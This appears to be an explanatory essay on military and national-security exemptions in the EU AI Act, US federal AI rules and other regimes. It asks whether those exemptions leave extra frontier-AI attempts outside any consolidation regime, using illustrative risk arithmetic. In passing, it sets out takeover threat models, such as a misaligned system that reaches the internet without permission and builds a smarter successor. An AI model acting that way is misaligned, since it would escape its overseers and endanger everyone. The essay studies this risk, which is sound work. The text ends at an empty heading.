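# National-security exemptions in AI regulation and the military development of frontier AI

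## What the exemptions are and why the number of frontier attempts matters

Governments usually exempt military and national-security work from their rules on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems (the finished products that people use) whose purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. The United States has no comparable federal law, but its rules for the government's own use of AI have a similar exemption. The White House Office of Management and Budget set out the current version in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It excludes AI that runs as a component of a national security system, a legal category for government information systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work.

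Under Vought's rules, a civilian agency that relies on a model for decisions with serious effects on people must follow minimum risk-management practices, and must stop using the model if it cannot reduce the risk. The rules do not place these duties on an intelligence agency that builds the same model into a classified network.

A national-security exemption is a clause, definition or legal doctrine that frees military, defence or intelligence work from a rule that applies to civilian work. These exemptions are old and mostly uncontroversial, since few people expect an army to file public documents about its weapons. They are a harder problem for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Some researchers think that a single sufficiently capable system outside its makers' control could do irreversible damage, so they want fewer projects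 to try to build one. A limit that applies only to civilian projects might then leave more attempts running than intended.

### How an exemption works

The EU exclusion depends on an AI system's purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm's online copy of the provision, shows that it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, adds that the exclusion applies whether a public or a private body does the work. A company that builds a targeting tool for an army and sells it for nothing else therefore benefits from the exclusion, but an army that passes its logistics software on to hospitals loses it for that use.

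Other exemptions depend on which body is acting, whatever it uses the AI for. Vought's memorandum applies to every "agency" under a statutory definition that excludes government-owned facilities run by contractors, including laboratories that do national defence research and production. It also requires the main federal agencies to publish an AI strategy that includes their most impactful current and planned uses. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies may leave those uses out of their strategies, even when they are purely administrative.

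The exclusion of national security systems depends on the information system the model is built into. The same model from the same company can fall under the rules on an agency's public website and outside them on its intelligence network. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the companion memorandum on buying AI has the same exclusion, so the exclusion applies to purchases as well as use.

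Secrecy can remove a duty even when no clause mentions the military. Vought told agencies to share the code and models they commission with the rest of government, and to publish them where practicable, unless the law on classified information forbids it or another exception applies. Other work needs no exemption because no rule covers it. Vought's memorandum binds only agencies, so a company that trains a frontier model on its own account has no duty under it, even if it has a military customer.

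Four questions make it possible to compare provisions this different:

- Whom does the exemption cover?
- At which stage does it apply: development, release or use?
- Which duties fall away?
- Who decides that it applies?

Whether an AI system is covered often depends on how the rules treat contractors. Vought's rules cover AI that others develop or acquire on an agency's behalf, but a definition in another statute excludes the contractor-run defence laboratories. A reader who checked only the memorandum's clause on national security systems would miss this exclusion.

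The stage at which an exemption applies matters more for frontier models than for most software, because a dangerous capability could appear during training, before anyone has released a product. The exclusion in the EU AI Act lists placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not training a model.

An agency exempt from one set of rules may still be bound by another. Vought exempted national security systems in a footnote, saying that other policies govern them. He pointed to the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy, the intelligence community's principles of AI ethics and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The existence of these policies does not show how much they require.

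Drafters tend to be vague about who decides what an exemption covers. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a legal-scholarship site, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, although the EU exclusion mentions only national security. If the agency that wants the exemption also draws that line, and no court or regulator checks it, the agency can largely set the exemption's scope itself.

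### The first critical try

The argument that the number of projects matters comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, presented it to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Engineers normally learn from failures. After a cabin fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA worked out the probable causes, changed the spacecraft, and went on to land on the Moon in six attempts out of seven. Yudkowsky thinks that developers can't learn this way about AI alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, once systems pass a certain level of capability. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* he calls crossing that level the "first critical try". Developers can run a badly aligned system below that level, watch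 it misbehave and fix it, but he argues that a badly aligned system above it kills everyone, leaving nobody to apply the lesson. One of his examples of a system above that level is one that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, made the same point using the Viking 1 lander, a space probe that no technician could reach once it was on Mars. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) He expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he says they will get neither.

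Here, a critical attempt means building or running an AI system so capable that people could not correct a failure to control it. The definition does not specify how likely such a failure is.

Most of the dispute is about that likelihood. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that any act resting on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second chance if the water is poisoned, but nobody worries because it almost never is. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. He also doubts that a critical try in the strongest sense has to happen. If power stays spread out and defences keep improving, perhaps no single AI agent will ever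 be able to take over alone, though he finds it harder to rule out a group of agents that could do so together.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, likewise expects people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error before AI reaches the dangerous point. Yudkowsky's defenders in the same thread accept that people will learn something but question whether it will be enough. Neither side has a measurement that settles this. The lessons would have to carry over from systems that cannot overpower anyone to systems that can, and nobody has yet observed a system that can.

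### Why fewer developers might be safer

If each critical attempt does carry a real chance of disaster, it matters how many people make one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, since chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. The leader's caution does not help much if a careless developer catches up soon after.

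One response is a consolidation regime, a legal or international arrangement that limits frontier development to one or a few supervised projects. The research organisation Forethought has studied this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Its note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined the idea for Western countries, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examined a version in which governments build AGI together.

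Yudkowsky and Soares do not draw this conclusion themselves. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they do not recommend an international AI coalition and want nobody to build superintelligence. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes the book's claim that everyone dies if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, a claim that makes no exception for armies. The argument for fewer developers therefore combines their account of irreversible failure with a lower estimate of how often attempts would fail.

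The sum itself is short. Let p be the probability that one critical attempt fails disastrously. The attempt turns out well with probability 1-p. If n attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others, they all turn out well with probability (1-p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1-(1-p)^n.

With p at 10%, five developers who each make one attempt produce a total risk of 41%. A single project reduces this to 10%. If an exempt military programme makes one equally risky attempt alongside that project, the total is 19%. The table gives the totals for other values of p.

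| Risk per attempt (p) | One project | One project plus one exempt programme | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares have so little interest in consolidation. When each attempt is nearly certain to fail, one supervised project is almost as deadly as five unsupervised ones. The case for consolidation is strongest when p is low or moderate, and in that range a single exempt programme roughly doubles the risk that remains under the regime.

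These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p. The 10% has some basis in expert opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But those estimates cover the whole future, so they already include every developer's attempts. If the 10% covers five independent attempts, each one carries only about 2%, and a single project plus an exempt programme comes to about 4%. The exempt programme still roughly doubles the risk, but the totals are much lower than if each attempt carried 10%.

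Independence is the weaker assumption. Developers use similar methods, and an exempt programme might start from a model that a civilian company had already trained. If a flaw in the shared method causes disaster, the attempts succeed or fail together, and extra attempts add little risk. For example, if p is still 10% but half of it comes from a flaw common to all attempts, there is a 5% chance that every attempt fails, and the remaining risk is independent. The total risk is then about 27% for five developers, compared with 41% under the formula, and about 15% for one project plus an exempt programme. If all the risk comes from the shared flaw, the total is 10% regardless of the number of attempts.

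The formula counts attempts, while a consolidation regime limits the number of developers. Carlsmith notes that a successful first critical try may be followed by others, because someone can go on to build a still more powerful system. One project that trains five such systems in succession makes five attempts. In *AGI Ruin*, however, Yudkowsky thinks the first developer to align such a system must use it to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one, which would end the series.

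The risk per project, p, may also change with the number of projects, n. A lone project might take more care because it has no rival to beat. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that this effect is smaller than it looks, since teams inside one project can race each other and ordinary regulation can slow a race between several. Rivals also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, and consolidation would remove some of that scrutiny. Overall, Forethought tentatively judges that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very unclear. An exempt programme could also carry a different risk from its civilian counterpart. If its risk were twice as high, at 20%, the total for the two projects would be 28%, and if it were half as high, at 5%, the total would be about 15%.

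### The argument under test

The exemptions and the arithmetic meet in one argument. It concludes that national-security exemptions leave open a protected channel of frontier attempts, which no civilian plan to concentrate AI development in fewer hands could reach. It needs four premises:

1. The exemptions free the development of frontier models, and not only their use.
2. Some exempt body makes a critical attempt of its own, or soon could.
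3. No other check does the work that regulation would do.
4. Nobody can draw a consolidation regime so that it includes this work.

The calculation depends on each premise. If the exemptions cover only the use of AI, a military project to train a new frontier model still falls under whatever rules bind civilian developers. If no exempt body is close to making a critical attempt, the number of attempts, n, stays at one however broad the exemption is. If there is another check, such as a budget committee, an internal safety rule or a supplier able to refuse, it might stop the attempt or lower its p. If negotiators can write a regime that covers military programmes, the exempt project comes under the same limit as the civilian ones.

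## The EU AI Act's military exclusion and similar clauses elsewhere

An exemption only frees a developer from rules that would otherwise apply, and outside the United States such rules are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only the EU legally required developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them. The EU AI Act is therefore the best text for testing premise 1, that the exemptions free the development of frontier models from rules, and not only their use.

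### The three parts of Article 2(3)

The opening of Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces with the related recitals, excludes areas outside the scope of Union law from the Act. It also preserves the Member States' powers over national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. Recital 24 bases this on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each Member State. Because the opening mentions neither AI systems nor AI models, a state could invoke it for a model as well as a finished product. However, the wording is vague about how far a state's powers extend once it hires a company.

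The Act's "military exemption" usually means its exclusion of AI systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is an excluded one, so the Act can cover one use of a system and not another. Under Recital 24, a company that sells a system for both military and civilian work must make it comply with the Act, but an army that buys the system has no duties under the Act when using it for military purposes. The same applies to a civilian product that an army later adopts, with or without changes.

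The last part of Article 2(3) covers systems that nobody supplies in the EU. The Act normally applies to a company abroad if people in the EU use its system's output, but Article 2(3) makes an exception when they use it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A firm outside Europe could run image-analysis software on its own servers, send an EU country's general staff a list of suspected missile sites, and have no obligations under the Act.

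The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give an official but non-binding interpretation of the Act's military and national-security exclusion, with examples of how its purpose test works. Under this reading, the Act does not cover a private firm that runs live facial recognition for a national intelligence agency, but it does cover a police force that runs the same software to find suspects, as well as the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and Frontex.

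### What the Court of Justice accepts as national security

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what these terms mean, and it has limited how far governments can invoke national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), a case about telecoms companies storing customers' data, the Court defined national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing acts that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. *Privacy International*, decided the same day, adds that a government cannot escape EU law merely by taking a measure in the name of national security. The European Commission cites later judgments in which the Court ruled that road safety and the organisation of the courts are not matters of national security.

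In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as confining the national-security exception to purely governmental activity. When a state puts obligations on private companies in a field that EU law governs, EU rules apply. The exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act covers work by any type of entity, including private firms. She argues that it arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks with the treaties and so overrides the Act.

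Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, conclude more modestly from the same judgment that the treaty did not require the EU to exclude military and security AI. This is easier to defend, because the legislature may have been free to write the exclusion even if it was not obliged to. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned how far existing rules on communications data reached, not whether the EU must regulate military AI.

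Even if Vogiatzoglou is right, the effect would fall on private firms that supply security agencies. A ministry that trains a model with its own staff is doing purely governmental work, so it would stay outside the Act on either view. Data-protection law might still constrain the ministry, because Vogiatzoglou notes that EU data-protection rules and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply if private companies first collected the personal data that a security agency processes. Those rules limit what data an agency may use, but not how capable its model may become.

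### How the wording changed

*Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) wrote while the law was still a draft, compares two early versions. The Commission's original proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Member State governments, negotiating in the Council under Slovenia's presidency, added national security to the exclusion, along with two exclusions for research.

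*First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the final Act as clearly aligned with the Council's position, and justifies the military exclusion by the need for international rules on autonomous weapons. According to Vogiatzoglou, negotiators settled Article 2(3) in the final stages of the trilogue, the three-way talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. They took most of the wording from a clause that Member States had tried to add to a draft privacy regulation in 2021, in response to the Court's rulings.

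The Commission's first draft and the Slovenian text both exempted systems "developed" for an excluded purpose. The final Article 2(3) drops that word and lists only placing on the market, putting into service and use. The change made little difference to defence developers because the negotiators also widened the research exclusion. The Slovenian text exempted research only if it did not lead to a product on the market, whereas the final Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of any kind until the product reaches the market.

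### The duties on general-purpose models

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024) explains that the Act originally dealt with AI built for particular purposes, such as screening job applicants. Legislators added general-purpose models after large language models surprised them in late 2022.

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Under Recital 97, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. The parts of Article 2(3) that depend on military purposes mention only AI systems. The research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters knew how to include models. A court could reasonably conclude that a military purpose does not exempt a company from its duties regarding the model itself.

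The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the duties that matter for frontier development. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the AI Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must estimate the compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate passes the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, which can be long before training ends. A developer may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, but the Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason to drop the classification.

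Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider must test it, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

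Under Article 2(1), the EU AI Act covers a provider of an AI system if it places the system on the market or puts it into service, which includes building it for its own use. The Act covers a provider of a general-purpose model only if it places the model on the market. That means supplying the model for the first time, for distribution or use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays.

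### Five cases

A company that sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to a defence ministry still has all the duties the Act sets for such models, because the public sale places the model on the market. It also has the systemic-risk duties if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company also sells a finished product to both, it must make the product comply, but the ministry has no duties under the Act for its own military use.

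Vogiatzoglou thinks that companies supplying both civilian and military markets will have to build at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. Recital 24 does not require this, since a ministry can buy the compliant version. A second version makes sense only if the ministry wants something that the Act forbids or makes expensive. The company must report serious incidents with its model, but a ministry that wanted an incident kept secret would probably rely on the opening words of Article 2(3). It is unclear whether the reporting duty or Article 2(3) should prevail.

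If the army then wants a version of the model tuned on its own manuals and intelligence reports, the legal treatment depends on who does the tuning. If the company does it, or has someone do it on its behalf, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues throughout the model's lifecycle. If the ministry does it, the ministry becomes a provider only when the tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold. Even above it, the ministry would have obligations only if it placed its version on the market, and these would mainly be to document its changes.

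A company's military version of a model can therefore face more regulation than an identical version the army makes itself. To reduce that regulation, the company could hand over the weights (the model's trained parameters) and let the customer make the military version. Its lawyers could also argue that a version supplied only to an army has never reached the market, or that the state has entrusted the company with a national-security task. Either argument could succeed, because the Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court.

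A defence ministry that trains a model from scratch and keeps it is not a provider of that model, because it has not supplied it to anyone in the course of a commercial activity. It therefore has no duty to give notice of the model, evaluate it or report incidents, even if the training compute is a hundred times the 10^25 threshold. The ministry needs the Article 2(3) exclusion only for the system it builds around the model, because putting a system into service for one's own use does trigger duties.

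Two readings of the Act would narrow that freedom. Hermanns and colleagues write in one passage that the Act applies to models put into service as well as models placed on the market, which could cover a ministry's own use, but Article 2(1) does not support this. The Commission's reading is more serious. Its FAQ counts a model as placed on the market when its owner uses it in internal processes that are essential to serving third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An intelligence agency that used its own model to decide whom to monitor would seem to meet this test. The agency would then have to rely on the opening of Article 2(3), which protects national-security powers in general terms and could cover a model.

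The exclusion is harder to apply when a contractor is involved. If a firm builds a model to order and the ministry keeps it under its own name, the ministry is more likely to count as the provider, and it does not sell the model to anyone. A firm that trains a frontier model on its own initiative and licenses it to the ministry is in a weaker position. It supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, and it cannot rely on the military purpose because that part of the exclusion covers only systems. Building the model into a finished product does not help either, since the Commission counts a model inside a system as being on the market. The firm's best argument is again the opening passage, which protects whatever type of entity the state entrusts.

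The military exclusion ends when an army gives one of its systems to the police, even temporarily. Recital 24 makes the police responsible for compliance, and the European Commission wants them to verify it before they use the system. The Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find particular victims, prevent specific threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects of certain crimes. Other police uses may count as high-risk. Constantino and van der Linden expect that a repurposed military system would need to meet all the high-risk requirements and carry a CE marking, the EU's mark of conformity, and they doubt that anyone can guarantee this.

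The boundary between policing and national security is disputed. The Commission treats any police work against crime or threats to public security as covered by the Act, yet the Court's definition of national security includes terrorism, which police forces routinely investigate. The Court separates the two by how grave and specific the threat is, but Vogiatzoglou points out that no manufacturer can apply such a test before it sells a product. The underlying model may also fall outside the Act even when the system is covered. A transfer from an army to a police force may not count as a commercial activity, in which case the systemic-risk duties would not apply.

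The last case, research before release, matters most for critical attempts. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except tests in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. None of these provisions depends on a military purpose, so they apply equally to defence laboratories, universities and companies.

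This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle, and the duty to manage its risks, begins with pre-training. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the Commission had promised to clarify what providers owe during development and then offered no significant explanation. The two texts fit together best if a developer must give notice during training when it intends to sell in the EU, but not otherwise. The European Commission supports this reading by describing the notice as applying to models that companies will place on the EU market. A developer could then change its legal position by changing its plans, and an outsider would have trouble checking either.

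### The critics and the reply

Most criticism of the exclusion comes from digital-rights groups, whose main worry is surveillance. In a position paper endorsed by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and several other groups, ECNL argued that nobody can define in advance which technologies are "exclusively" for national security. Its example was NSO Group's phone spyware Pegasus, which the company presented as a national-security tool but which was allegedly also used for ordinary law enforcement, with human-rights violations around the world. ECNL feared that governments would revive banned kinds of AI under a national-security label. It proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and allowing national-security exemptions only where strictly necessary and proportionate.

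EDRi's policy adviser Aljosa Ajanovic later said in an interview for *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that checking a military system only when it enters civilian use is too late, because by then regulators can no longer fully examine how developers gathered the data, trained the model and chose their assumptions. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX was not persuaded, because military AI keeps changing after it passes a test.

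Constantino and van der Linden partly support Gambula, noting that the Dutch law on intelligence services requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithms, much as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. They add that such safeguards may be weak in states with questionable intelligence practices. Gambula accepts that the EU cannot oversee military AI centrally, so its shared defence standards apply only where national authorities adopt them.

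His reply is a good answer to the charge that European armies can buy unreliable software without any checks, but a much weaker one to premise 1. Procurement and certification check whether a product does what the buyer ordered. A model can pass even if its general abilities go far beyond the order, and nothing in Gambula's account suggests that certifiers look for such abilities. EDRi's objection has a similar limit because it concerns systems that return to civilian use. Regulators would never get that late chance to inspect a model that stays on a classified network. How well military oversight works inside a ministry is a separate matter.

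### Other countries and international bodies

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. The exemption for national security is slightly narrower. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human-rights law, and democratic processes. Constantino and van der Linden found that a December 2023 draft exempted only "essential" security interests, but the final text omits that word. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such general exception and still binds the same states. The Framework Convention also excludes research on AI systems not yet available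 for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to what premise 1 describes. Article 4 excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, and lets the executive specify by presidential decree which AI qualifies. Unlike the final EU clause, this exclusion covers development. The Act also requires operators to identify and reduce risks over the lifecycle of systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. A military system covered by the decree would be exempt from that duty from the start.

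China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply only to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a military laboratory needs no special exemption. This resembles the in-house case under the EU Act, except that the Chinese measures apply when a service is offered to the public rather than when a system is supplied commercially.

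The UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 that created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance limits both to the non-military domain. Neither body can impose duties on developers, so the limit doesn't exempt anyone from a rule. But it means that the panel, which governments set up to assess evidence about AI, is not supposed to assess military programmes. A future treaty that relied on the panel to learn who was training what would lack information about military programmes, where premise 2 most depends on it.

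Beyond these texts, there are often few rules from which a military would need an exemption. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, and that prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Prohibitions on use do not restrict training, whether by a military or anyone else.

### Premise 1 outside the United States

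South Korea's law fits premise 1 as written. The outcome is similar in the EU and China for a state that trains its own model, but the military exemption is not the main cause. A European ministry can train a frontier model without notifying the European Commission because it sells nothing, and it could still do so if the EU deleted the military and defence wording from Article 2(3). To cover that ministry, legislators would need a duty that applies to training runs above some amount of compute and also binds state bodies. They would then have to address Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to member states.

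Civilian companies can use the same gap. A company that trained a frontier model in Europe and kept it for its own research would have roughly as few duties as the ministry, until it used the model in ways that the Commission treats as placing it on the market. More attempts in Europe could therefore go unregulated than premise 1 suggests. But a private firm that sells a frontier model to an army probably does have to meet the Act's duties for models, unless it can persuade a court that it is carrying out a national-security task.

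These texts currently apply to few programmes that could make a critical attempt. Schwab and colleagues estimate that even France's Mistral AI, which trains and releases its own general-purpose models, has stayed below 10^26 operations, the threshold for a "frontier" model under California's law. The most capable models mostly come from the United States and China.

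## US rules and the category of national security systems

Most of the companies that train the most capable models are American, but the main US rules on AI bind only federal agencies. Those rules exclude national security systems, a category that Congress created for computer security long before large language models existed. Premise 1 is that this exclusion frees frontier development from regulation. Whether that is true depends on what the category covers and whether any rule would otherwise apply.

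### What counts as a national security system

Section 3552 of Title 44 of the US Code defines national security systems, as part of the law that determines who sets security standards for federal computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces the definition in its glossary. The definition covers any information system used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organisation on an agency's behalf, if the system meets either of two tests.

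One test concerns function. A system passes if it

- serves intelligence work,
- helps to make or break codes for national security,
- lets commanders direct military forces,
- includes equipment built into a weapon, or
- is essential to carrying out a military or intelligence mission.

Under the other test, a system qualifies if special procedures protect it at all times because an executive order or an act of Congress has authorised keeping its information classified.

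The definition excludes routine business software such as payroll, finance and logistics, but in CustomsMobile's copy of the statute this exception applies only to the last item on the function list. The Pentagon's ordinary payroll software is therefore outside the category, but payroll software on a permanently classified network is inside it because it meets the secrecy test.

The definition covers information systems, so applying it to a model requires looking at the computers involved. An intelligence agency that trains a model on its own classified computers is using a national security system. A company that trains a model for general sale in a commercial data centre is not, even if the Pentagon later buys access, because the company is not running the data centre on an agency's behalf. A contractor that trains a model for an agency on the contractor's own machines is a harder case.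 The answer would depend on whether the machines handle classified data or serve one of the listed functions.

Federal law also contains a narrower definition. The U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023), part of the rules on managing government IT, covers only systems "operated by the Federal Government", so a contractor's system could meet the broader definition but not this one.

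Civilian agencies also have national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (June 2026), which reorganised the security of these systems, gave a committee 60 days to set up a working group to distinguish them from other systems in civilian agencies. Agencies had evidently been making this distinction in different ways.

Vought's 2025 memorandum does not apply to AI that runs inside a national security system. It also exempts AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop particular applications for an agency. A government laboratory could therefore be exempt even when it uses unclassified computers, if its research is general enough.

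### The federal documents from 2023 to 2026

The sequence is confusing because presidents replaced some documents and left others standing.

| Date | Document | Main subject here | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Company reports on very large training runs | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| March 2024 | OMB memorandum M-24-10 | Ordinary agencies' use of AI | Vought replaced it in April 2025 |
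| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and its framework | AI in national security systems | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Ordinary agencies' use of AI | In force |
| July 2025 | Executive Order 14319, on "woke AI" | Language models that agencies buy | In force |
| June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | AI in national-security work | In force |

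Only Executive Order 14110 put a binding federal duty on frontier developers themselves. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train the largest models, how they protected the training and the finished weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or more than 10^23 operations if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The order required companies only to report, so a company could disclose an alarming test result and continue training.

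The order's duty to report on models applied to "companies", so an agency that trained a model with its own staff did not have to report it. A separate duty to report very large computing clusters also covered individuals and "other organizations or entities", but the order did not make clear whether that included government laboratories. The nuclear-weapons laboratories are hard to classify because private contractors run them. Los Alamos, for example, is operated by a company called Triad National Security.

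This gap was less serious than it looks, because Biden wanted the reports so that the government would know what private firms were doing, and a president can ask his own agencies directly. But the Commerce Department would have had no routine way to learn about a classified training run, so its reports could not have given a full count of large runs in the country. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished its proposed rule to make the reporting regular.

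The other Biden documents dealt with the government as a user of AI. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) places M-24-10 and NSM-25 in one series of actions that carried out the 2023 order. M-24-10 covered ordinary agencies. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the text of NSM-25, called for a counterpart for national security systems, which the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) provided. Every federal use of AI was to come under either M-24-10 or the framework, so national security systems excluded from M-24-10 were then subject to a separate set of substantive rules.

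The framework banned agencies from tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone, or removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. It treated other uses as "high-impact", including classifying a person as a suspected terrorist. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks in writing, test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, obtain a review from people who had not developed it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to go ahead, though officials could grant waivers.

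One item on the high-impact list comes close to the failures that worry Yudkowsky. It covered malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in a way that risks the software spreading on its own. But the item applied when an agency was "operating or deploying" the software. The framework's text covered AI that the government developed as well as used, yet its bans and safeguards depended on what an agency did with the AI, and it left out most research, so an agency could have trained a model of any size without triggering those bans or safeguards.

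NSM-25 went further on testing, mostly for companies. It gave the AI Safety Institute, a unit within NIST, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. Testers were to check, among other things, whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The agencies concerned, rather than the institute, remained responsible for evaluating AI that the government might use for national security. NSM-25 also directed agencies developing certain models trained on biological or chemical data to follow the institute's safety guidance, but only if they made those models available to the public, so neither provision covered secret models.

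NSM-25 remained in effect for more than sixteen months after the order that had called for it was revoked, but its practical force over that time is doubtful. In April 2025, Vought listed examples of the policies that govern national security systems and did not include the 2024 framework, although it was still formally in effect.

President Trump's "woke AI" order of July 2025 also treats national security systems separately. It told agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for language models in national security systems. A year later, Trump put a similar rule for the national-security agencies into NSPM-11. Those agencies could therefore be excused from the purchasing rule and still have to avoid embedding ideological bias in their AI.

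### What NSPM-11 allows

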